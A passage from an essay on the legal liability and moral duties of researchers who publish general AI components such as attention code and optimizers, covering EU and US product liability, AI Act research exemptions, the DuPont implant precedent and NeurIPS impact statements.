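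The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, and a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts. Later lawsuits against OpenAI, including one that the parents of teenager Adam Raine filed in August 2025, also treat a chatbot as a defective product. But OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, so these cases can't resolve much about the liability of separate suppliers. Congress could act before the courts do. Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

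### The wrong dose under both systems

Suppose first that the chatbot company runs the group's attention code and a silent error in that code changes the dose. In the EU, the chatbot company is liable for a defective product. If the group sold the code, it is liable too, and it can't blame the chatbot's design for an error in its own code. If it released the code for free as part of its research, it is exempt. The model developer is not liable if its model was sound, but it would be if using the faulty code in training had made the model defective.

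In the United States, a group that sold the faulty code would be liable under the first part of section 5, assuming the court accepts that code is a product. A group that gave it away probably wouldn't be, because section 5 applies only to businesses that sell or distribute components. The patient could try to prove negligence. The warranty disclaimer in a free licence might not prevent this, since the patient never agreed to the licence, but a court might well decide that the group owed no duty to a stranger several steps down the supply chain.

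If the code is correct but the model has learned dosing badly, the group isn't liable in either system. The chatbot company is again the main defendant in the EU, because it sold a medication chatbot that gave unsafe doses. The model developer's position depends on the uses it offered the model for. A general model may not be defective just because it is unfit for medicine, in the same way that a kitchen scale isn't defective just because a pharmacist weighs drugs on it. A developer that clearly ruled out medical use could argue that the defect lay in the chatbot's design. This would be much harder for a developer that advertised its model to health companies.

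An American court would probably reach similar results by different reasoning. The developer could rely on the rule about expert buyers unless the model itself was defective. It would lose much of that protection if its engineers had helped design the chatbot, because the patient could then argue, as Garcia did, that the developer had substantially participated in the design.

The careless clinic is the easiest case for the component researchers and the model developer, who owe nothing because they supplied sound parts. Using the chatbot badly doesn't by itself make the clinic a manufacturer, so the clinic would face an ordinary negligence or malpractice claim, which the directive leaves to national law.

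The chatbot company could still be liable. A European court has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a company might well foresee that a busy clinic would skip a check or that parents would ask about their children. If the chatbot never asks how old the patient is, the court could find the chatbot defective despite the written instructions. The clinic's fault wouldn't then reduce what the company owes the patient. In many American states, a jury would instead divide the damages between the clinic and the company according to each one's share of the blame.

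### Tracing a fault in a learned system

These answers depend on knowing what caused the error, but a wrong dose might come from the attention code, the training data, the fine-tuning or the chatbot's instructions, or from several of them together. Critics of part-by-part liability object that engineers can't remove one part of a trained model and test it, as they can with a car's brake.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws on the rules for component suppliers. It proposes that courts consider the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far each party contributed to the harm.

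Expertise and efficiency favor holding the group that wrote the code liable for a coding error. If sound code is used poorly, the setting and the fact that the group didn't foresee the use weigh against holding it liable. The factors therefore give sensible results in the clearer cases, and courts can also apply them to arrangements that section 5 doesn't cover. But to apply the last factor, a court must know how each party contributed, and that may be impossible to find out.

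Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2% of its answers with correct attention code, and in 3% with a faulty version. In 10,000 answers, the faulty version produces 300 wrong doses, of which about 100 are due to the fault. The chance that the fault caused any particular wrong dose is therefore

(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

American civil courts usually require proof that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. If these percentages were the only evidence, every patient would lose against the maker of the code, even though the faulty code had caused 100 wrong doses. The statistics alone would be enough only if the fault pushed the error rate above 4%, double the original rate. A court could instead make the code's maker pay a third of each patient's losses, but courts rarely divide liability this way.

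Engineers can sometimes get better evidence by putting the patient's question to the chatbot again, once with the faulty code and once with a trusted version, and keeping everything else the same. If only the faulty code produces the wrong dose, the patient has a strong case. This works only if the chatbot company kept the conversation, the software versions and the random choices the program made while writing its answer.

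The comparison doesn't work well for faults in training, because someone would have to train the model again. That could cost far more than the patient's damages, and the new model might differ for unrelated reasons. If the model has learned dosing badly, there may be no single faulty part. A court can then treat the whole model as the defective part and hold its developer liable. This is workable, but it is close to placing the duty on model developers from the start.

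The EU directive makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.

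The patient can use these rules against the chatbot company without mentioning attention code. To recover its money from a supplier, the chatbot company then has to identify which part was faulty. The presumptions exist to help injured people, and national law governs claims between companies, so the chatbot company would probably have to prove this without them. If it can't, it bears the whole loss, even if the error was in someone else's code.

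## The case for exempting researchers of general components

The university group already avoids most of these claims if it gives its code away, because Article 25(4) of the AI Act and the EU's product liability rules both make exceptions for free software. Supporters of a full exemption go further and want researchers of attention methods, optimizers and other general components to have no legal safety duties for what others build with their work. While lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, a coalition of commercial and non-profit open-source organisations asked for something similar in a letter that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, posted online. They wanted the Act to make clear that developing free AI components together and putting them in public repositories doesn't trigger its requirements.

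### Foresight, control and cost

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. The researchers could hardly have assessed the risk that a clinic would use a model based on it to advise patients on drug doses. If the law had required them to list the dangers of later uses, they would have had to guess.

Researchers also can't take back what they have published. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but a research group can only post corrected code and hope that people install it. It can't control old copies inside companies' products or withdraw an idea that people have already read. University groups usually earn nothing from those products, so they have no revenue from them to fund safety work or compensation.

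Complying with legal duties also tends to cost about the same whatever the size of the organisation. Suppose a legal review of a new method costs $30,000. That is 0.01% of a $300 million corporate research budget, but a fifth of a $150,000 university grant. A volunteer facing that bill would not publish. The duties could therefore leave component research to the large companies that critics most want to restrain.

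These points are convincing for risks that depend on the application, but they are much weaker for coding errors, which the group can often find with little effort and without foreseeing any particular use.

### Would someone else have found it?

Supporters also argue that a researcher adds little to any eventual harm, because others would soon have found the same method. This often happens. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what became the RSA encryption method in 1973, four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently. In December 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google published a way to compute attention without storing the full table of scores. About five months later, Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which uses a similar trick to save time as well as memory.

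Suppose a new method causes products that use it to give 20 wrong doses a month, and a rival group would have published the same method six months later. Over ten years the method causes 2,400 wrong doses, but the first group's decision to publish accounts for only 6 × 20 = 120 of them, or 5%.

The calculation is sound, but as an excuse it proves too much. The clinic could equally say that another clinic would have offered the chatbot, and the chatbot company could say that a competitor would have built it. If everyone in a crowded field can use this excuse, nobody is responsible for harm that all of them helped to cause. The argument also weakens another part of the case for an exemption. If a rival would publish in six months anyway, discouraging one group costs society only six months of the method's benefits. (A duty that discouraged the rival too would cost more.)

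Inevitable discovery is a reason not to blame researchers for a sound idea, but it doesn't excuse faulty code. A rival might well have found the same attention method and yet probably wouldn't have made the same coding error.

### Code as speech

In the United States, researchers can also appeal to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Bernstein v. United States* began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel decided two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers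 use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

Although well known, the decision is a weak precedent. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. The panel had also said it was not treating all software as expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does when it runs.

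A law requiring researchers to get a permit before publishing an attention method would probably face a serious constitutional challenge. A lawsuit over code that calculates wrongly is different, because it doesn't require anyone to get permission to publish. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide, but it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product. Free speech law therefore protects a paper and the source code printed in it well, but gives less protection to a library that companies install and run. This is close to the European distinction between information and software.

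### The research exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act protects research mainly through two paragraphs of Article 2. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call them the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption.

Article 2(6), the scientific-use exemption, covers an AI system or model that was both developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Putting a system into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose. A university that builds a program to analyse cancer images and uses it only in its laboratory is exempt, but a hospital that starts diagnosing patients with such a program is not. A university that buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for research is not exempt either, because the company didn't develop the tool solely for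 research. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system that developers began as a medical product and later decided to finish as a research tool.

Article 2(8), the development-phase exemption, also covers commercial work. It exempts research, testing and development on a system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The chatbot company can therefore ask an unfinished chatbot thousands of dosing questions in its own offices without following the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. But the Act doesn't define "real-world conditions", so it isn't always clear when a system has left the laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues discuss an AI system that listens to consultations in a hospital and sends the data to a laboratory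 without showing doctors any results. They think this might count as real-world testing if the system is meant for diagnosis, but probably not if the developers are only checking its microphones.

An attention method is neither an AI system nor a model, so the university group doesn't need either exemption for the method itself. It may need them for the models it trains to test the method, and for demonstrations. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that publication can end the protection. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and uploading a model to a public site might count as placing it on the market even if the download is free. A model with a user interface is a system, so an online demonstration may be one too.

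On this reading, a group that demonstrated its attention method with a dosing chatbot on its website could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need to manage risks, document the system and maintain it after release, and could be fined up to €15 million for breaking the rules. Article 2(12) wouldn't exempt the group, because its general exclusion for free and open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows.

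Other lawyers read the Act more generously. Meszaros and colleagues treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt. A system also reaches the market only through a commercial activity. Under EU product guidance, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly the supplier provides goods, what kind of supplier it is and what it intends. Wernick and Meding reply that commercial activity under the Act can include professional work. That seems too strict for a university that posts one demonstration with a paper, but it is plausible for a company laboratory that regularly releases models. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models without interfaces, to state that the models are only for research, and to require downloaders to accept that limit, but they admit that such disclaimers might not protect a researcher whose system poses obvious risks.

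In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which MLex dates to 4 December 2025, the Commission said it would prioritise guidance on the two exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and for developing medicines and medical devices. No dedicated guidelines appear to have followed in the year since. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices touch on the exemptions, but only as they apply to those bans.

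The Commission also lacks a settled definition of "scientific research" to work from, because no EU law defines the term in its binding provisions, according to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026). The Commission proposed a definition for the EU's main privacy law in November 2025, and Wyber thinks it could become a reference point for other laws. A broad definition would help company laboratories, and a narrow one might exclude university projects with industrial partners, even though some public funders require such partners.

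### Light duties for organisations that maintain free code

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software, offers a compromise between a full exemption and ordinary duties. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. It places no duties on people who contribute code to a free project that they aren't responsible for, such as a volunteer who corrects a line of attention code.

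The law does give some duties to "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved, report flaws that attackers are exploiting and serious security incidents. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaching these duties.

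Companies that sell finished products have most of the duties. They must check the free components they use, and if they find a security flaw in one, they must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix they have written. Maintainers therefore receive this information without a contract, and the AI Act doesn't require one for free components.

The university group probably wouldn't be a steward if it posted its code once with a paper, but its university might be if it supported the code for years while companies built products on it. The law wouldn't deal with the wrong dose, because it covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, not errors in arithmetic, and it excludes products that fall under the EU's medical-device rules. But legislators could copy its structure for safety faults, with no duties for casual contributors and a few inexpensive ones for organisations that maintain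 widely used code.

### Five cents of Teflon

The best historical evidence for an exemption comes from jaw implants. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the joint between the jaw and the skull, which it made partly with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but later found that they were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and the patients sought compensation from DuPont, which could afford to pay.

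*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (House Judiciary Committee, 1998) gives lower figures of less than $100 in sales and "several million dollars" in legal costs. Both sources give the same number of lawsuits, and in both, DuPont's legal costs far exceeded its sales.

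DuPont had told implant makers that its materials weren't made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgment. After the lawsuits, it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also left that market, during separate litigation over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

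Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose implant makers would pay anything from 0 to 1 for a unit of material, spread evenly, so that a fraction 1 − p of them buy at price p. The material costs nothing to make, but each unit sold brings the supplier an expected legal cost of l. Its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2. A legal cost of 0.2 raises the best price from 0.5 to 0.6, and a fifth of the customers stop buying. Once l reaches 1, the most any customer would pay, the supplier can't make a profit at any price. It leaves, and continues to sell to industries that don't bring lawsuits.

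They then compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline, not just a general distrust of implants. The suppliers' own patenting showed no significant decline, so most of the damage was to the downstream companies that needed their materials.

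Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they don't subtract the benefits of any injuries avoided. They also warn against treating liability as generally bad for innovation. Earlier studies found that it led on average to more research spending and more patents, and Galasso and Luo later found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits seem to lead firms to develop safer devices. Liability harms innovation when a large supplier serves many industries, earns little from the risky one and can't predict its legal costs. They name AI as a field where this might happen again.

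### What Congress did for the suppliers

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the Act, a supplier of materials or parts isn't liable for harm from an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the agreed or published specifications. A court can usually dismiss the supplier early, on written statements, before the costly exchange of evidence. If a later judgment against the manufacturer shows that the supplier's negligence caused the injury, the court can sometimes bring the supplier back into the case, such as when the patient is unlikely to get full compensation from the others.

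In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, President Clinton called the Act "very narrowly crafted" and noted that suppliers had never been found liable (Clinton, 1998). He had vetoed a broader liability bill in 1996. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years after the Act, although Galasso and Luo don't claim to have measured the Act's effect precisely.

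Some members of the House Judiciary Committee opposed the bill, pointing out that almost every implant said to be running short still had several manufacturers, and often many, and that courts already dismissed claims against blameless suppliers. They may have been right about the implants then on sale, but the patent figures concern devices that nobody had invented yet. And winning in court didn't help DuPont much, because defending the cases was so expensive. An exemption for researchers would likewise have to let courts dismiss cases quickly, because years of expert evidence about attention code could ruin a university spin-off even if its defence eventually succeeded.

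### Selling a material and publishing a method

The case for protecting researchers is stronger than the case for protecting DuPont in one respect, because researchers can't choose who uses their published work. DuPont could refuse to supply implant makers and go on selling Teflon for other uses. The committee's report assumes "purchase and sale among identifiable parties". A research group that publishes a method can't exclude hospitals, so if it fears medical lawsuits, it has to keep the method from everyone, including people who would use it for poetry apps. It also can't raise the price of something it gives away. Under the model, it will publish only if the reputation or satisfaction it gains is worth more than the expected legal cost, which could come from any product in the world.

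In other ways it is weaker. When DuPont stopped deliveries, implant makers ran down their stocks and had to look for another material. If a research group stops publishing, everyone can still use its earlier methods, so only future improvements are lost. Patients also sued DuPont because it was rich and had sold the material. They have less reason to sue a university group that sold nothing, and *Garcia* suggests that merely making a technology public doesn't turn its inventor into a component supplier. The chilling effect is still a prediction, because people who publish AI components haven't yet faced a comparable wave of lawsuits.

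The 1998 Act is also narrower than the exemption some researchers want. It protects companies that license others to make a material, which is fairly close to licensing a method, but a supplier remains liable if its material doesn't meet its own published specifications. A similar rule for attention code would protect a group whose sound code was used in a bad chatbot, but not one whose code was less accurate than the group had stated. However, a group could avoid liability by publishing no accuracy figures, which would leave users worse informed.

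### Company laboratories and the limits of an exemption

Most of the case for an exemption is about university groups and volunteers, but companies such as NVIDIA, Meta and DeepSeek also help develop and publish important components. These companies can afford tests and lawyers, and DeepSeek controls how it uses its components in its own products.

An exemption for everyone who does research would protect corporate labs as much as a doctoral student. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would let units such as Google Health use the AI Act's scientific-research exemption in certain circumstances. An exemption only for universities would also be crude, because papers often have authors from both universities and companies. It would be better to protect publishing an idea, whoever does it, and to keep ordinary duties for anyone who sells a component, adapts it for a customer or uses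 it in a product. Businesses that maintain free code for commercial users could have light duties like those of a steward, such as publishing known errors and giving users a way to report new ones.

Researchers exempted from legal duties would still have moral and professional ones. Under *Recital 25* of the AI Act, which explains why the Act exempts research, researchers are still expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards. The AI conference NeurIPS also has rules on the harms that authors should consider. If the university group learns that its code gives wrong numbers on a common chip, it should warn users and correct the code, even if no court could make it do so.

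## The case for asking component researchers to foresee harm

A researcher who knows of a fault can simply warn people. It is harder to say how much effort a researcher should put into looking for harm that nobody has noticed yet.

### Recklessness, negligence and the freedom of science

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. Following Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but should have noticed it. Her example is someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is negligent if he never thinks about the fire spreading, and reckless if he thinks about it and doesn't care. Either way, he is to blame for the damage to his neighbours'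 land.

Scientists also have duties that come with the job, such as reporting data honestly and reviewing each other's papers. Douglas thinks these add to a scientist's ordinary duties rather than replace them. Some jobs reduce ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, doesn't have to report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody in science has the job of considering consequences on the scientists' behalf. An overseer who took it on would have to follow each project closely and be able to change decisions at every stage, which would end the scientists' independence. Douglas concludes that scientists must either think about the consequences themselves or let someone else control their work.

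Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, defended the opposite view. He wrote in 1947 that in trying to understand nature, "man can dare to accept no handicaps". On Douglas's reading, Bridgman thought knowledge so valuable that society should free scientists from responsibility for what follows from it. She replies that nobody values knowledge that highly. We don't let scientists test chemicals on children, even though such tests might be the only way to fully understand what the chemicals do.

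This is a good reply to an extreme position, but Bridgman's own was more careful, according to Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*. Jalloh's Bridgman wanted to keep outside values from influencing how a scientist judges a theory or an experiment. He objected to duties that society imposes on scientists, but not to responsibility that they choose to take on. In 1946, before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe, worried that scientists might be relying on a weak argument that the bomb wouldn't make the ocean explode. (His stated reason was that the public might turn against science if it found out. The explosion itself, he remarked, "would not very much affect a world of dead men".)

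On this reading, Bridgman and Douglas disagree less about component research than they seem to. Fear of misuse shouldn't change a measurement of whether an optimizer speeds up training, but researchers should still check their code before releasing it. Bridgman's argument also suits an independent scientist better than a component researcher at a company, whose employer already helps decide what they work on.

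J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, raised a more practical objection. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote that no scientist can hope to work out what his research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He thought that taking responsibility for the results had achieved very little and would achieve little in future, though he didn't oppose it.

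Douglas gives a counterexample from Oppenheimer's own project. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, some physicists worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and Bethe showed that this was impossible. But that was a direct physical effect of the test, which physicists were well placed to calculate. Oppenheimer was talking about what people would later do with the physics, and he seems mostly right about that.

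### An optimizer with foreseeable harms

The university group that publishes the optimizer in our earlier example, which cuts training compute by 40%, can easily foresee the kinds of harm that might follow. Training models will cost less, and some people will use them for fraud or build bad medical chatbots. But the group can't tell which clinics or patients will be affected.

This ignorance alone doesn't excuse the group. The man who burns his field doesn't know whose barn will catch fire either. If the group promises in its paper that large models will be cheaper to train, it has already predicted how its work will affect strangers, so it can't claim that only the bad effects were unforeseeable. Douglas points out that scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work, partly to persuade others that it matters. This makes it fairly easy to find out what a reasonable colleague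 would have foreseen.

The comparison with the fire has another weakness. Only dry grass separates the field from the barn, but a model developer, a chatbot company and a clinic stand between the optimizer and the patient, and each makes its own decisions and has its own duties.

The group would also find it hard to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Let B be the total benefit of AI models and H the total harm, and suppose the optimizer increases all uses of models by the same fraction g. Its net effect is then

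gB − gH = g(B − H).

If an optimizer that saves computing power increases AI's benefits and harms by the same proportion, it is worth publishing if the benefits exceed the harms, and not otherwise. Studying the optimizer more closely can help the group estimate the size of the increase, but not whether the benefits exceed the harms. The increases may not be equal, since cheaper training might particularly help small companies that escape the safety rules for large models, but the group has no special knowledge of that either.

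Coding errors are a much clearer case. Douglas wants scientists to consider what happens if their work goes wrong as well as if it succeeds. An error in the optimizer or the attention code causes harm and brings no benefit, so the only thing to weigh against that harm is the effort of checking. Negligence here can be defined fairly precisely as failing to run the checks that a competent colleague would have run.

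### Speeding up general capabilities

The formula leaves out timing. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that researchers who care about safety should consider how far their work speeds up AI in general. If a method makes models more capable at everything, developers may reach dangerous abilities sooner, before anyone has learned to control them. They therefore favour projects that improve safety relative to capabilities. They suggest that researchers fill in a questionnaire about their own projects, which includes efficiency and optimization among general capabilities, so most research on optimizers would count as work on general capabilities.

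A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold each year. Saving 40% has the same effect as having 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much computing power, which developers would otherwise reach after

ln 1.67 / ln 4 ≈ 0.37 years,

or a little over four months. If a rival would have published a similar optimizer six months later, the group has moved AI forward by about four months, but only until the rival's paper would have appeared. That is a small effect for one paper. A field that publishes dozens of such improvements has a much larger one.

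There are several objections. Cheaper training also helps safety researchers at universities, who often can't afford to train models of a useful size. If only cautious people leave component research, others will do the work with less concern for safety. Some people also think faster progress is good because it would bring medical and other benefits sooner.

The argument seems reasonable as advice to someone who wants to reduce risk and is choosing between projects. It is much less convincing as a duty for all component researchers, since most of their work aims to make models cheaper and more capable. A duty to avoid this would in effect require most of them to change jobs, and justifying it would take much stronger evidence that the present pace of progress is too fast.

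### Tracing a model's judgment to people

A different argument concerns who is responsible after something has gone wrong. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) criticises companies and legislators for treating a model as solely responsible for its failures. Singhal argues that a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests. On this account, a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they didn't foresee. Singhal wants to trace responsibility back to everyone whose judgment shaped the model.

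Researchers of general components play only a small part in this account. Singhal describes the architecture and optimization as procedure, which developers supply, while much of the content of the model's judgment comes from the data and rankings. If a model has learned dosing badly, the error traces back to the people who wrote or selected the medical text and those who rated the model's answers, not to the university group, which had no opinion about doses to pass on.

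However, the distinction between procedure and judgment isn't entirely clear. Singhal accepts that training transforms the judgments people put into a model, sometimes producing behaviour that none of them anticipated, and the optimizer is part of that process.

Tracing everyone would also produce an absurdly long list, including a nurse who once posted a comment about doses on a forum. Singhal deals with this by holding people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This excludes the nurse and leaves component researchers answerable mainly for faults they could have found and corrected.

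Singhal's most useful proposal is that incident reports should record who made each decision as well as what the model did. After a wrong dose, investigators would ask who chose the attention code and whether anyone compared it with a trusted version. Otherwise, the group that wrote the code might never learn that it was involved.

### What NeurIPS has asked of authors

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference tried to make foresight part of publishing by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences. Authors could write that this was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a particular application, which would describe many papers on optimizers.

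Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 185 (10%) had effectively opted out. That count includes 45 ambiguous cases and excludes another 29, so the share could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. The opt-out rate was much higher in theory (25%) and optimization (24%) than in applications (2%). Still, about three quarters of authors in optimization wrote something, though their statements averaged only 118 words.

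Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found a similar figure in a closer reading of 300 statements, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. In 27 of the statements (9%), researchers gave the theoretical nature of their work as a reason to expect no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30 (10%), researchers also described their work as theoretical but mentioned indirect or possible effects on society. Researchers doing similar work therefore disagreed about whether it had consequences worth discussing.

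In 90 of the 300 statements, the authors discussed efficiency, which most optimizers and attention methods are meant to improve. They usually treated it as a benefit, for example because it lowers costs or energy use, though a few noted that it could also make surveillance easier. This supports the suspicion that authors foresee good effects more readily than bad ones. Ashurst and colleagues found a smaller imbalance across all the statements, which had an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", though they call this measure crude.

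NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors had to say whether they had described the limitations of their work and discussed its possible negative impacts, but they could answer "no" about impacts without having their paper rejected for it. Any discussion of impacts counted towards the page limit, which NeurIPS raised from eight pages to nine.

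In its 2022 guidelines, NeurIPS accepted that foundational work can affect society, but said a paper on a generic optimization algorithm didn't need to mention that people might use it to make deepfakes faster. The current checklist, as printed in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026), still uses the test behind that example, which is that authors should point out a harmful application if there is a "direct path" to it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, has a slightly broader rule. It encourages researchers doing foundational work to discuss risks if they see any path to an application, direct or not.

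The deepfake example is sensible. If every optimizer paper had to mention deepfakes, readers would learn nothing from the warning about any particular optimizer. But researchers should still give some thought to the harm a general method could cause. Under the code of ethics in its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) expects researchers to consider foreseeable harm from side effects as well as from direct use and misuse. An optimizer that sometimes ruins a training run without any visible sign could have such side effects. Its authors could report these failures under limitations without predicting effects on society.

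### Four possible duties

Component researchers could have several duties, some much more demanding than others. Douglas (2014), in *The moral terrain of science*, distinguishes minimum demands from ideals, and the duties of individual scientists from those of their community. A task that is too much for one research group may be reasonable for a whole field.

Stating known failure modes is the least demanding duty. NeurIPS already asks for much of this in its question about limitations. For attention code, the authors could list the chips and input lengths they tested, the largest error they found when comparing it with slower, trusted code, and any settings that gave wrong results. This might take a day or two if they have already run the tests. They might fear that reviewers will mark them down for admitting faults, which is why Beygelzimer and colleagues promised to tell reviewers to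 reward honesty. The statement could prevent a wrong dose if the chatbot company reads it and avoids an unreliable setting, but it can't help with errors the authors haven't found.

A more demanding duty is to test for side effects that matter for safety. NeurIPS's code of ethics and Douglas's view that scientists should consider the consequences of error lend some support to this duty, though neither specifies a test for components. A group with a new optimizer could train small models with it and with an older one, then compare how often the models get rare facts wrong, repeat personal data or lose their safety training after fine-tuning. A model trained with the new optimizer might do as well on average but worse on rare cases, such as drug doses for children. The test is worthwhile only if components change such behaviour.

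It needn't be expensive. Training a model with a billion parameters on 25 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, this takes

1.5 × 10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 375,000 seconds,

or about 104 hours, at a cost of $260. Five runs with each optimizer would cost $2,600, and the group would probably need several of them for its paper anyway. Designing good tests would take more effort, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

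Foreseeing harm would suit the research community better than individual groups. Douglas (2018) argues in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research* that the scientific community as a whole has more demanding duties than individual scientists do. A conference or a public funder could pay for one shared set of tests, and each group would then only have to run it.

The group could also have a duty to warn adopters when it learns of a new fault. Similarly, NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security flaw in someone else's system to follow the owner's disclosure procedures. For its own code, the group would need a notice on the download page, a way for users to report problems and perhaps a mailing list. Each warning takes little effort, but somebody has to stay responsible after the student who wrote the code has left. A warning could save developers months of looking for a silent error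 in the wrong place, but it wouldn't reach people who copied the code and never looked at the page again.

Delaying or limiting release is the most demanding duty. NeurIPS proposes safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users accept a code of conduct before getting access. Douglas gives the example of biologists who paused their recombinant DNA work until they had met at Asilomar and found ways to make it safe. A delay of a few weeks to fix a serious error in attention code is easy to justify, but keeping a sound optimizer secret is much harder, because everyone loses its benefits and rivals may soon find the same method. Publishing a paper but withholding the code wouldn't help much either, since a competent programmer can often write the code from the paper's description.

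It seems reasonable to expect anyone who releases code that others will use to at least state known faults and warn users about new ones. Safety tests should depend on how widely people are likely to use the component and on the group's resources. Researchers should rarely withhold a component, and Douglas herself expects the vast majority of research to continue.

### The charge of empty paperwork

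Critics can reply that busy researchers will treat all this as a formality, and what happened in 2020 partly supports them. In a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, most took less than two hours to write their statement, and many saw it as a burden. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that in many ways the process encouraged authors to do as little as possible. Two hours for each of the roughly 9,400 papers submitted that year would have totalled 18,800 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

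The checklist hasn't solved the problem. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" to the question about impacts and explains that it briefly discusses a benefit but no harms. This answer is honest and within the rules, but it gives readers no information about what might go wrong.

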